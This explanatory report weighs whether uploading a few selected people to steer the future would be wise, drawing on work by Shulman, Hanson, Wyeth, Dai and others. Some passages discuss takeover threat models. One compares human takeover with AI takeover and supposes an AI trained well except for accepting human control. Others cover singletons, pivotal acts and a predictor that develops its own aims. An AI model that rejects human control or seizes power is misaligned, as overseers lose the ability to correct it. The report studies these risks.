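# Uploading a small group of people to control the future: the arguments for and against

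## What the proposal is and where it came from

A whole-brain emulation, or upload, is software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one, but economists, philosophers and people who worry about advanced AI have been asking since the 1990s what would happen if somebody did. Some of them have proposed choosing the first few people with great care, emulating them before the technology is open to anyone else, and letting them steer the long-term future, either temporarily or permanently. In this report, "the proposal" means this plan, and "the first batch" means the people chosen.

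Supporters of the proposal mostly want protection from machines that can outthink humanity. They expect such machines to be built and don't trust anyone to give them decent goals, whereas an emulated person would at least start out with human goals. Opponents reply that humans with enormous power have a poor record, and that nobody has a fair way of choosing the first people to upload or a good reason to obey them.

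### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

A simulation matches the outputs of its target by any means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from a 2008 technical roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Max Schons, who led the 2025 project, says in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that emulation means "replicating the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior".

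Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. This matters for the proposal because a ruler's hardest decisions come in situations where there is no record of what the person would do, and an imitation is least reliable in those situations.

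Making an emulation takes a scan, a model and a computer to run the model on. Current scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, slice it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections between them. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that scanning one human brain would cost something like $100 billion with today's electron microscopes, and perhaps $4 billion with an optimised form of expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve it.

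The scan records the brain at a single moment, so the builders also need the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. Neuroscientists understand the responses, which take milliseconds, fairly well. They understand much less about the slower changes behind learning and memory, and most demonstrations so far leave those out. An emulation without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. According to the memo, an emulation with slightly wrong rules would resemble a person on long-term medication, recognisably the same but with altered learning, emotional regulation and personality. Such errors would be a problem for this proposal because it chooses people for their character.

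By the memo's estimate, running the model at ordinary human speed would take between 10,000 and 40,000 top-end AI chips (H100 class), plus a real or virtual body to supply sights and sounds and carry out actions. The field is far from this. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, and the best model of it moves realistically but can't learn and isn't a copy of any particular worm. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

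### How an emulation would differ from any earlier person

Suppose it worked. The result would have one person's memories and temperament, together with some abilities that no human being has ever had.

Copying is probably the most important advantage of emulations. It takes thirty years to produce a surgeon, but an emulated surgeon could be duplicated in the time it takes to copy a very large file. The copy could start work at once with the same skills and, at first, the same motives. Emulations could also think faster if they ran on faster hardware. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon notes that the United States was about four years ahead of the runner-up in building the nuclear bomb, and that a four-year lead would give emulations running at a thousand times human speed four thousand years of thinking. This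 assumes there is hardware to spare. If a single emulation running at ordinary human speed fills a data centre, the early ones will be few and slow.

An emulation can also be stopped and stored as a saved state, a snapshot from which new copies can start. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines saving a worker at a moment of peak alertness, starting a copy for each short task and deleting it afterwards. An experimenter could select for loyalty in a similar way, by putting copies through staged situations, inspecting their software directly, and keeping the state that passed. Shulman also expects experimenters to use software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes. Most attempts would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but an experimenter willing to delete the failures could return to the saved state and keep trying until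 something worked.

The power to copy, pause and edit an emulation belongs to whoever controls the computer it runs on. A thief who stole one copy could make a million slaves from it and torture them without leaving marks. An emulated person who doesn't control the hardware is therefore closer to a prisoner than a ruler. For the proposal to give the first batch any power, its members need secure possession of their own machines, or the owner of the data centre will rule instead.

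### Whether anyone would be inside, and who

None of these abilities depends on consciousness. Shulman sets mental states aside at the outset, arguing that software that functions like a human brain could do the mental work of nearly any human whether or not it feels anything. Governing is mental work, so an emulation could rule without being conscious. Consciousness therefore has little effect on whether the proposal would succeed in handing over power, though it matters a lot to whether the result would be worth having. Personal identity matters for more practical reasons, because it affects who would volunteer for a destructive scan and whether a mandate given to a living person passes to the software.

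Seth Baum argues in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* that even one uploaded brain could be copied into a vast population of very fast thinkers, and that humanity would be unlikely to keep up. He was responding to economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which some biological humans survive at the margins on investments in the upload economy. Baum finds that too optimistic, because uploads so much smarter than humans should find a way to take the investment income as well. Humanity would then die out unless the uploads chose to support it. The world may still contain experiences worth having if the uploads are conscious, but otherwise everything that made human life worth living would be gone. Baum thinks there is some reason to expect that uploads would be conscious, but he considers the chance that they wouldn't be a reason not to upload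 at all. He is undecided on whether uploads would manage the planet better. Faster minds might solve climate change or the nuclear problem, but uploads packed into a few megacities would be easy to bomb.

Baum's argument is about replacing people, which the proposal needn't lead to. It would be strange for a few dozen uploads without feelings to govern eight billion people, but the world would still contain experience. The danger comes later, when the first uploads have to advise everyone else on whether to follow. They would say that uploading had preserved their inner lives perfectly whether or not it had, since a working copy of a person says what the person would say.

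The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives an argument that doesn't rely on such testimony. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with perfect electronic substitutes. Consciousness must then vanish suddenly, fade, or stay. Sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron, or a piece of one, could end consciousness. Fading would produce people who have lost half their experience and sincerely insist that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness stays, provided that perfect substitutes are possible.

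Chalmers is much less sure about whether an upload would be the same person. If a scan leaves the original Dave alive, most people would say that the living man (BioDave) is Dave and that the software (DigiDave) is a copy. It is then hard to see why killing BioDave should turn DigiDave into Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking that one would survive a destructive upload, but he would still hesitate to try it. The first volunteers will have to be people who don't hesitate, and selecting for that may have nothing to do with selecting for wisdom. Whether the upload keeps the original person's mandate looks easier to settle than whether it is the same person, because a legislature could declare that the emulation holds the office, though it would also have to specify which copy does if there were a hundred.

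### Versions of the proposal

People who endorse something like the proposal often differ considerably on how many people to emulate, how much those people should be allowed to do, and where their authority comes from.

Some versions of the proposal involve uploading only one person, which leaves nobody of equal standing to object when that person goes wrong. Others imagine a team of ten or several dozen people, who could watch each other. The number of uploads can be misleading, though, because a million copies of one person would all have the same point of view, at least at first.

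The narrowest version of the proposal appears in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue that includes Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart. It discusses a plan by the researcher known as davidad to achieve human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The plan would upload people who work on AI safety and run them faster. These emulations would have jobs but no other role. In a wider version, a trusted team prevents anyone from building dangerous AI, works out what humanity should do next, and then steps down. In the widest version, the first uploads establish a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that no rival can challenge.

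In the middle version, a team that can stop every AI project on Earth must be able to inspect and overrule every government, so it would have a singleton's powers, though it would promise to give them up. The narrow version may not stay narrow either. Salamon argues that emulation is not a stable end state, because if human researchers can design a general AI, emulated ones can do it sooner. Whoever sets that AI's goals will decide much of the future, even if their assigned task was narrower.

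A government or a group of governments could announce the selection openly, argue for it and set terms, or a laboratory with an early lead could act first and explain afterwards. Shulman describes a route by agreement, in which states that distrust each other enforce a treaty through joint teams of emulations. Other writers often don't say who would authorize the team. This is a large omission, because the same team with the same powers could be a lawful emergency government or a group that had seized power in a coup, depending on who authorized it.

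### How the idea developed

The proposal began as a forecast in a 1994 essay by Hanson, on which Shulman draws. Hanson asked what would happen if emulation arrived before anyone could write intelligent software from scratch. Using labour economics, he argued that copies would be cheap, so they would multiply and wages would fall. Lenders would decide whom to emulate first, and would choose people for their ability and willingness to work for very little, not for their virtue. Hanson also noted that if emulating a new person cost far more than copying an existing one, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job. Who went first would then matter enormously, even with nobody in charge. Hanson was fairly relaxed about the risk of emulations taking over, which he compared to the world's short people rising up against the tall. He thought the best insurance was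 to let emulations live, trade and work among everyone else.

Shulman was more worried. He argued that competition among emulations would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's aims, and that over time it might eliminate most of what humans care about. A singleton could stop this, but one with bad values would also be a catastrophe. Near the end of his short paper, he gave an early version of the proposal, suggesting that humanity might do best to shape the character of the early emulations "through careful selection, testing, and cultivation", and let those emulations form the singleton.

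People on LessWrong, a forum where those concerned about AI have long debated such schemes, later argued that an emulation's values might change as it made itself smarter. It might do this by altering many copies of itself at random and keeping the best, and each round could shift its values as well as its abilities. Going slowly would help, but only if everyone with the technology did so, which favours a monopoly or strict regulation over open access. They also argued that, without deliberate selection, the first people uploaded would be a worse group than a random sample. Early scans will be dangerous and these experiments will produce many broken copies, so volunteers will tend to be reckless or untroubled by what happens to the copies.

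The question took its present form in a LessWrong exchange in 2025. A defender of emulation called it the only convincing way to get a powerful agent that shares a person's values, and hoped for a world of many competing emulations, eventually perhaps including everyone. A critic asked what would stop some of them from doing terrible things with the resources of whole galaxies. The defender answered that the first few batches could be chosen for their competence in philosophy. The critic objected that this was far from a world of competing equals, because the people chosen would not be representative (they would be disproportionately atheists, for example), and asked why they would upload anyone else once they had power. The defender replied that they personally intended to bring in many others in the second batch. The rival plan in these debates is to pause AI development and enhance human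 intelligence, which is Wei Dai's first choice.

### What would have to go right

For the widest version of the proposal to end well, six things must happen. They are listed in the order of the argument, though in practice choosing the people would come first.

1. Human values carry over. The emulation has to wake up caring about what the person cared about, and those values have to be good enough to build on. The essay *3. Uploading* denies the second half outright: even extremely good parents are not selfless enough for anyone to trust them with superhuman abilities.
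2. The first batch gains control, ahead of governments, companies and any rival AI.
3. Its members keep their character and values. Power must not corrupt them, and they must not suffer value drift, meaning change in what they care about that their earlier selves would not have endorsed.
4. Somebody chooses the right people, using tests that can tell them from the wrong ones.
5. Enough of the world consents. Otherwise the first batch may have the ability to rule, and even the competence to rule well, without legitimacy, the moral right to do it.
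6. The rulers share power or hand it back before lock-in, the point at which nobody can reverse the arrangement any more.

If each of these had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all of them would hold about 53% of the time. At 80% each, it would be 26%. But they aren't independent. A good choice of people makes both corruption and a refusal to step down less likely, while an open selection process helps with consent but probably hurts the attempt to gain control, because it warns every rival. Some failures are also worse than others. If the first batch never gains control, the world has lost some money and time and may have started an arms race, but there may be no second attempt if its members gain control and then become corrupt.

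Not every version of the proposal needs every condition. Uploaded safety researchers who only think faster don't have to take power. A laboratory that seizes power doesn't need consent, but its plan depends even more on the character of a few people whom nobody else has vetted.

The proposal also needs the technology to arrive in time, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that it probably won't. According to the memo, AI that matches humans in every area will probably come first. Even with help from superintelligent AI, the first human emulation would then take about six months if everything worked on the first try, and more realistically over a year. In that case, the first people uploaded would wake up in a world that already had a very powerful AI, whether or not anyone controlled it.

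## The case for: human values and more time to think

The case for the proposal takes for granted that emulation could arrive in time to matter, either because the 2026 memo is wrong about the order of events or because governments have halted AI development for long enough. On that assumption, it runs roughly like this:

1. Something much more capable than today's humans will eventually have most of the say over the future.
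2. The future will go badly unless that something cares about human interests.
3. Nobody knows how to write down human values, so nobody can reliably put them into a machine designed from scratch.
4. An emulation has a complete set of human values from the start, and other people already know the character of the person it came from.
5. Emulations running faster than biological people could do years of moral and technical work before events overtook them.
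6. Humanity should therefore want a few well-chosen emulations to be in the lead.

Someone can have human values, in the sense of wanting the usual human things, and still not care much about other people's interests. Supporters therefore also need a reason to think the chosen people would use their power to benefit everyone else, and much of their dispute with critics is about whether such a reason exists.

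### Values that nobody has to write down

Anyone who tries to list what makes a life good will leave things out. Health, friendship and freedom come to mind easily, but few people would think to add variety, because they have never had to live the same good day over and over. A powerful machine that pursued the list literally could deliver everything on it and still create a world that nobody would want. Copying a brain avoids the need for a list, because the builders have to reproduce the brain accurately but don't have to know which parts of it make the person care about fairness or get bored.

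People also have a lot of experience of understanding human minds, so they may be better at predicting an emulation than other kinds of AI. *Whole brain emulation*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts this in favour of the technology. It also warns that human motives might not survive in such a strange digital environment, and that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel.

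This experience is most useful when it concerns a particular person. A sixty-year-old candidate has colleagues, relatives and perhaps enemies who can describe how the candidate behaves after losing an argument. A newly trained machine has no such record. But none of the people who know the candidate have seen how he or she behaves with a thousand copies and nobody of comparable power, which is the situation the proposal could create.

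Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, defended emulation in the 2025 LessWrong exchange. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), he looks for a way to get a person's values into software without waiting for brain scanners. A program would learn to predict a person's next action from what they perceive and from measurements of their brain and body. If the measurements were very recent, the program could simply detect a decision the brain had already made. The trainers would therefore supply older and older measurements, so that the program had to reproduce the thinking that leads to the decision.

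The program might learn to imitate the person without becoming the same mind. Wyeth takes this concern from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who compares the program to an alien actress who must be smarter than you to predict what you will do. A human-level mind can produce one plausible human action, but giving good probabilities for all the actions a person might take is harder, so training could produce a clever predictor with its own aims. Wyeth accepts the argument but notes that the two tasks are equally hard when the person's behaviour isn't random at all, and he hopes the brain measurements will bring the program close to that point. He would also train it from scratch instead of adapting a large language model, so that a failed attempt probably wouldn't be much smarter than a human. Until somebody solves this problem, a scan looks like a more trustworthy source of inherited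 values.

### More time to think

Wyeth imagines uploaded people doing alignment research, the study of how to give AI systems the right goals, at a hundred times the present speed. Ten such researchers would do a thousand researcher-years of work in one calendar year, and each would have a subjective century to follow a line of thought. The 2026 memo puts the limit for early emulations at about five times human speed. Ten of them would then do fifty researcher-years of work in a year, which a laboratory could also get by hiring fifty people. Speed would still be a modest advantage, because some problems, especially in philosophy, require one person to hold the whole argument in their head for years.

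Wyeth also suggests that one person, without a team or any power, could make use of an emulation's speed. They could run their own emulation for twenty seconds at a time to check whether they were about to take a step in their reasoning that they would soon regret.

The value of a lead in thinking time depends on what other AI developers are doing. Wyeth expects emulations to gain less from additional computers than ordinary AI does, and he guesses that this disadvantage will grow with scale, because human brains are inefficient and bad at redesigning themselves. He therefore sees faster research as a way forward only if somebody pauses the more dangerous kinds of AI development. Without a pause, the emulations would have to work out how to make themselves much smarter, which he thinks is very hard.

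He mentions in passing that a small team of early emulations might instead carry out a pivotal act, a single decisive intervention that removes the danger from everyone else's AI. The team would need a singleton's powers to do this, and their fast thinking is no reason to trust them with those powers.

Using emulations to gain time also has risks. 80,000 Hours points out that humanity might have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one, first to emulations and later to AI that surpasses them. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true human emulation would help humanity greatly, but argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, because the partial results would speed up ordinary AI.

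### Wyeth's four definitions

Wyeth begins with what he calls an existence proof that a more capable agent can be aligned with a less capable one, meaning that their goals match. A faster copy of a person's brain would be more capable than the original and might still want almost exactly what the original wants. He suspects that this is essentially the only example. He distinguishes whether an emulation would be enough (sufficiency) from whether anything else would work (necessity).

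| Claim | Meaning | Wyeth's view |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. | Confident |
| Strong upload sufficiency | Near-perfect alignment between an emulation and its original is possible, even to the point where the emulation acts purely on what the original wanted before uploading. | Approximately true of some people but not all |
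| Weak upload necessity | For a typical person, it is very difficult in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with her unless it contains an emulation of her, openly or in effect. | He has never seen a convincing plan that didn't involve uploading |
| Strong upload necessity | Only an emulation can be a perfectly aligned successor. | A very strong claim, but reasonably plausible |

Weak upload necessity is the least obvious of these. Wyeth imagines an AI system that learns what a woman wants by watching and helping her. As its tasks become more varied, it needs a better and better model of her to predict her preferences, until the model amounts to an emulation. If the system succeeds, it will have uploaded her without anyone planning to. A commenter objected that any powerful program dealing with a person would build an accurate model of her, including a program trying to manipulate her.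 Wyeth answered that what matters is whether the program uses the model as a core part of making its own decisions.

To illustrate weak upload sufficiency, he imagines emulating a psychologically normal person picked at random. The emulation will very probably want her to survive, and if it has a comfortable virtual environment and secure hardware, it will start removing dangers to her. If it becomes a singleton, it will protect her carefully and give her privileges that improve her life. It won't want anyone to take her apart for her atoms, and if it builds a smarter successor that does so, it will have made a mistake.

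This should reassure only the original, because a singleton devoted to one woman's welfare could satisfy the definition and still be a disaster for the other eight billion people. The example also works only if the original is alive. A first batch of uploads made by destructive scanning would have no originals to protect, and could be loyal only to what those people had wanted before the scan.

Wyeth questions how long strong sufficiency would last. An emulation would tend to drift from its original, and would have to keep studying her to understand what she wanted. He suspects that under most conditions strong sufficiency eventually fails, leaving an emulation that cares only a little about its original, or perhaps not at all.

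Indexical values, which refer to oneself, cause a different difficulty. Wyeth wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and it wouldn't satisfy him if somebody else solved them. His emulation can fulfil that wish only if his idea of himself includes the emulation. He thinks this would work for some people but not for those whose values are highly indexical. A faithful copy of a self-centred person will also be self-centred, which is a problem for everyone else.

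Wyeth also doesn't believe in "human values", the phrase on which the inherited-values argument relies, and advocates only aligning one agent with one person. When a commenter suggested training a single network on the whole of humanity, he replied that a simulation of all humans has no values of its own. Somebody would have to extract a consensus with something like a voting system, and the result would depend on arbitrary choices about how the simulated people interact. If he is right, a small first batch can't carry human values into the future on everyone's behalf, only the values of its members, who may or may not care about the rest of us.

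### From having human values to serving other humans

In *3. Uploading* (2023), Roger Dearnaley disputes the inherited-values argument. He has seen people assume that humans must be aligned with human values because they have them, and he calls this dangerously false. Everyone has human desires of their own, he argues, but devotion to other people's desires is unusual enough to have a special name, love. He gives the example of Joseph Stalin, whose human desires did not benefit the citizens of Russia. He adds that if humans were aligned with one another, nobody would have developed locks or law enforcement.

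Dearnaley doesn't think people are as bad as the hypothetical machine that turns everything into paperclips. Apart from the few percent who are psychopaths, they have consciences and some sense of fairness. But he sets a far higher standard for anything with superhuman abilities. A well-aligned agent would have no self-interested desires and would preserve itself only to go on helping. He compares such an agent to an angel, a standard no candidate for the first batch of uploads will meet.

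He therefore thinks somebody has to solve AI alignment before uploading is safe, whereas supporters want uploading first because they doubt that anyone can solve alignment in time. He argues that uploads aren't aligned with each other either, so a race to self-improve would leave most of them, and the biological humans, at the mercy of the winner. The only practical protection he sees is a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest upload.

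Dearnaley's standard may be too high if the realistic alternative is a machine with no concern for people. The proposal then needs only someone decent enough to do better than that machine. Stalin is weak evidence about a person chosen by others for kindness who never sought the job, because he fought his way to power. Dearnaley's more general point is harder to answer. A person who is kind by ordinary standards can still put their own projects and family ahead of strangers, and this does limited harm only because ordinary people have limited power.

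A commenter on Dearnaley's essay suggested a way round the problem. If alignment research were stuck, scientists could edit, monitor and control an emulated person, since they would have full access to a kind of brain that neuroscience already partly understands. The commenter called the idea dystopian but would accept it to save humanity. However, the emulation would not be in charge, and safety would depend largely on the people controlling it and much less on the values it inherited.

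A commenter on Wyeth's post raised much the same objection. The commenter had known an almost completely amoral chief executive, and had ancestors who wanted communities that punished all dissent. The commenter added that somebody out there would lovingly recreate Hell and start sending people to it. A perfectly faithful emulation of such a person would be as dangerous as any rogue machine. Wyeth answered that this seemed a much smaller risk than the one humanity already faces from misaligned AI. He had in mind uploading more than ten people, at least once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some turned out to be evil, he said, the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

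That answer works better for a large and varied population of emulations than for the small group proposed. People can restrain a sociopath today because the sociopath is much weaker than all of them together. Ten emulations could restrain an eleventh in the same way, unless the eleventh had become too powerful. If the whole group went wrong, the biological humans outside it would be unable to intervene.

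Wyeth's ranking of the two risks is also open to dispute. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that it would be worse for a person to seize the world with the help of AI than for an AI to seize it. Evolution and ordinary life have often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, while developers train AI systems to be helpful and honest and can watch them much more closely.

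However, the comparison should be between the humans and AIs that would seize power, and these will be unusual. Davidson grants that this makes the AI look much worse, since a takeover would suggest that its training had failed. But the training might have failed mainly to make the AI accept human control, in which case its other values could still be fairly good. The people most willing to seize power are also likely to be worse than average, and humans are more prone than AI to sadism and revenge. Still, a human ruler who is already secure and rich has less reason to mistreat anyone. Davidson presents all this as a rough note. A commenter on LessWrong recalled that various people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

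Davidson's human ruler takes power without being chosen, whereas other people would choose the first batch of uploads. This weakens the part of his case that depends on who grabs power, but not the part about evolution, which shaped the kind candidates as well as the cruel ones. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They draw on evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped at least some of our values, perhaps including favouring one's own group, in ways that undermine our reasons for trusting them. The attraction of copying a brain is that nobody has to sort through its contents, so an emulation would inherit any such values along with the rest.

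### Whether only the person can work out what the person wants

The critic in the LessWrong exchange was Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency and a longtime writer on AI safety and philosophy. He asked Wyeth why only an emulation could be aligned with a person. In principle, programmers could give an AI a complete ranking of possible outcomes and let it pursue the best one, though Dai doesn't recommend trying this now. He suspected that Wyeth's real objection was to first turning a person's confused wishes into a ranking. If so, the objection depended on a position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether any are true.

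Suppose that a man would rather keep his savings than take a holiday, would rather take the holiday than buy a car, and would rather buy the car than keep his savings. No ranking can fit all three preferences, so at least one has to change. Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* includes three views that bear on what should happen next:

- There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn drives, emotions, vague intuitions and circular preferences into consistent ones.
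- There are no such facts, so all the man can do is reflect until he makes up his mind. Each person's reflection does settle on one answer, however, and people can reasonably call that answer their real values.
- Reflection doesn't settle. A cup of coffee, or the order in which he happens to meet the arguments, could lead the same man to different conclusions.

If a person's values are whatever they would settle on after reflection, their own thinking determines what those values are, and running their mind may be the only way to find out. Wyeth basically agrees, and adds that someone's values may be about as complicated as their whole mind, so working them out exactly more or less requires running it. Even very committed utilitarians, whose main principle is simple, usually care a little extra about themselves and those close to them, which makes their values far more complicated.

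If there are facts about how to repair confused desires, an AI that knew them could use them to repair anyone's desires, and nobody would need an emulation. Emulation might even be a mistake, because Dai suggests that an emulated person could be unable or disinclined to make the philosophical progress needed to find those facts. If so, a perfectly aligned successor for many people could not be an emulation, which is the opposite of Wyeth's strong necessity claim.

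Wyeth isn't sure that even one person's values always settle into a single equilibrium, and guesses that it depends on the person's environment. Dai pointed out that his own list already includes the view that reflection doesn't settle. If that view is right, it would be a serious problem for the proposal, because an emulation lives in an environment that somebody designs. Whoever arranged its reading, company and working hours would influence what it came to value. A century of fast reflection would then produce one of many sets of values that the person could have reached, with no special reason to think it was the right one.

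Dai also objected to basing a plan on any metaethical assumption, since philosophers disagree widely and are unlikely to resolve the matter in time. Two months later, in November 2025, his *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* compared the practice to amateur cryptography. As an intern, Dai had to attack a random-number generator whose inventor had rejected the standard advice that amateur designs are very likely to be insecure. He objected to people confident enough in new metaethical ideas to build highly consequential systems that depend on them, but not to people who only come up with such ideas.

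Wyeth replied that his plan didn't depend on the assumption. If there is a correct way to complete one's values, some emulations may find it or learn how to build an AI that can, and they will have plenty of time once the immediate danger has passed. If nobody can ever find it, he considers the situation intractable anyway. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* describes a similar argument, that anyone with an aligned AI at least as good at metaethics as they are can delegate the thinking to it. A faithful emulation meets that condition, at least at first. Wyeth's reply works if the group acts on the conclusions of the emulations that get the answer right. In a large population, those emulations might prosper while others stayed confused, but in a group small enough to rule the world, the confused members' mistakes would affect everyone.

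Wyeth and Dai also want different things from a plan. Wyeth wants to stop AI from killing everyone, and is less concerned about wasting 10 or 20% of the future's potential. Dai answered that even the wish not to die is badly defined, because an AI that cared just enough to keep people in a comfortable zoo might satisfy it. He considers uploading carefully selected people somewhat acceptable but much scarier than his own plan, partly because power corrupts. He also worries that selfish values might turn out to be correct, or to be where reflection naturally leads. If so, giving the first people uploaded more time to think could make them less willing to serve anyone else.

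### How much safety an emulation would add

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that the safety case for emulation is weak. The memo gives a 10% chance that copies of specific trusted people would provide a safety benefit that no other method could provide with fewer resources.

A copy of a trustworthy person may not be trustworthy. Small errors in an emulation could make it resemble a person on medication or, at worst, someone drunk or insane. Even a perfect emulation would face circumstances that no human has been in. Making it smarter would be a far larger intervention than any drug, with effects that are hard to interpret. According to the memo, researchers can also see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put far more effort into shaping and testing the model. This comparison may be too harsh on emulations,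 because an emulation is also software and its keepers could record every simulated neuron. However, they would have had much less practice interpreting the recordings.

The memo also considers keeping an emulation for AI developers to study as an example of human values. It argues that language models trained on human writing already contain a rich model of those values, and that researchers can interview living people without killing them. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to learn what humans value. It is a weaker objection to the proposal, which needs rulers who are moved by those values, because someone can understand values without being moved by them, as a con man may understand those of his victims.

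These judgments cover only the early stages of the transition to advanced AI. The memo leaves open whether emulations might be useful later, for example in a long reflection, a period in which humanity works out what it wants before doing anything irreversible. With AI development halted and nobody in a hurry, it would matter much less that emulations were slow and expensive. But there would also be less reason to leave the thinking to a few of them, since everyone else would have time to think too.

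## How a few emulations could gain control, and what it would cost

Eight billion people would outnumber the first emulations, however trustworthy, and would have armies, courts and access to the power switch. In 2010, Shulman described how emulations might overcome that disadvantage. His argument starts with one productive worker and ends with a state that no rival can defeat. Most of it assumes that running an emulation costs less than paying a person.

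### From one worker to a workforce

If a laboratory emulated one good engineer, it could run her faster to get more engineering done per week and copy her to staff a whole department. The copies could also work more consistently than she did, because the laboratory could start every short task from a saved state in which she was working at her best. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, one copy would first read up on the problem. The laboratory would then save that copy's state and divide the job among new copies made from it, which would already know the background.

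Reusing the best state raises output only once, but better training can keep raising it. The laboratory could teach thousands of copies by different methods, test them, start the next round from the best performers and delete the rest. Some of the lessons would work on other people's emulations, but others would depend on quirks of this engineer's brain and help only those who had copies of her, so her lineage's advantage would grow with each round.

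All this requires deleting an enormous number of copies, and most people would object to being deleted. The members of a superorganism don't object, and Shulman thinks some people alive today hold views that would lead them to accept deletion. He cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. Someone who expects to survive the machine might see being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might see it as a real death but accept it for a cause. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her unfinished projects.

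Even a selfish person has a reason to produce unselfish copies. If the engineer is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she would want them trained to care about each other as much as about themselves, because that would get her most of what she wants.

Competition would then spread superorganisms, which are lineages of copies with shared aims. Once copying had pushed wages down to the rent on the hardware, a slightly more productive lineage could pay slightly more rent, pricing out emulations who insisted on living their own lives. Superorganisms would also have less trouble with piracy. A company that sold an improved emulation would depend on the courts to stop customers from copying it, whereas a superorganism could limit its own numbers and spend the profits on further experiments.

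A government could ban all this within its borders. But Shulman, relying on Hanson's growth models, thinks an emulation economy might double every few weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would be about 8,000 times larger after a year. Countries with such a ban would have to drop it or accept that somebody else could disarm them.

### From a workforce to an army

A laboratory that can select emulations for engineering skill can also select them for loyalty, by testing copies and keeping the saved state of one that passes. Shulman argues that a government could use copies of it to staff its whole army, civil service and police with billions of officers who all have the same loyalties, and replace each officer with a fresh copy after a short time so that those loyalties don't change.

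Rulers have always depended on large numbers of people who might refuse an order, and soldiers sent to fire on a crowd have sometimes gone home instead. If all the soldiers are copies of one person in one state of mind, the commander can first test a copy in a staged version of the situation. If that copy fires, the others probably will too.

There could be one such officer for every other resident. In Shulman's account, a force of this size could stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, and it could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The copies would enforce either equally well, so the outcome would depend on whom the government had copied and who gave the orders. A mistake about either might be permanent, because a police force of copies would have no dissenters to begin correcting it. Shulman accepts that superorganisms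 would raise the chance of a singleton with terrible values, as well as the chance of one that could end the competition among emulations.

He also gives an example of how superorganisms might change war. In it, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. A surprise attack by either would destroy the other completely, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the aggressor's inhabitants. If those inhabitants care about their own survival, a 90% chance of death should deter them from attacking. For a superorganism, the loss is no worse than the deletions of an ordinary day. The survivors can take the loser's resources, build new hardware and fill it with copies.

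Recovering from a 90% loss means growing tenfold, which takes a little over three doublings. If the economy doubles every three weeks, the aggressor recovers in ten weeks, whereas at 3% growth a year it would need 78 years. The example therefore depends at least as much on fast growth as on self-sacrifice. It also leaves out any third power, which would have several weeks to attack an aggressor reduced to a tenth of its strength. A software enemy would also be hard to destroy completely, because it could keep saved states in a bunker. The example is more worrying if the enemy is made up of biological humans, who can't do that.

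### Hanson's reply

Hanson, whose 1994 essay Shulman had drawn on, disagreed in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He suspects that Shulman thinks of a mind's values as something like a small file that is easy to install in every part of a large system. Hanson doubts that anyone can separate values cleanly from the rest of a mind. Copies who adapt to different jobs may come to want different things, and finding and removing those differences could take a lot of work. Values are more unified within one brain than within a family or a species, and more unified within a firm than within a nation. If emulation made values easier to share, he would expect somewhat larger groups to share them, but he sees no reason to expect a single group that covers the world.

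He also thinks that a lineage of short-lived copies will innovate less. Suppose a police force starts a fresh copy of the same detective every Monday. She is always loyal and rested, but she has never met her informants. If the force instead lets one copy work on fraud for a year and another on murder, each becomes better at her own job, but there may be no way to merge them into one detective who has learned both. A single version that is best on average may be worse at each task than a specialist. Written notes would help, though people who take over a long investigation from its notes usually miss things.

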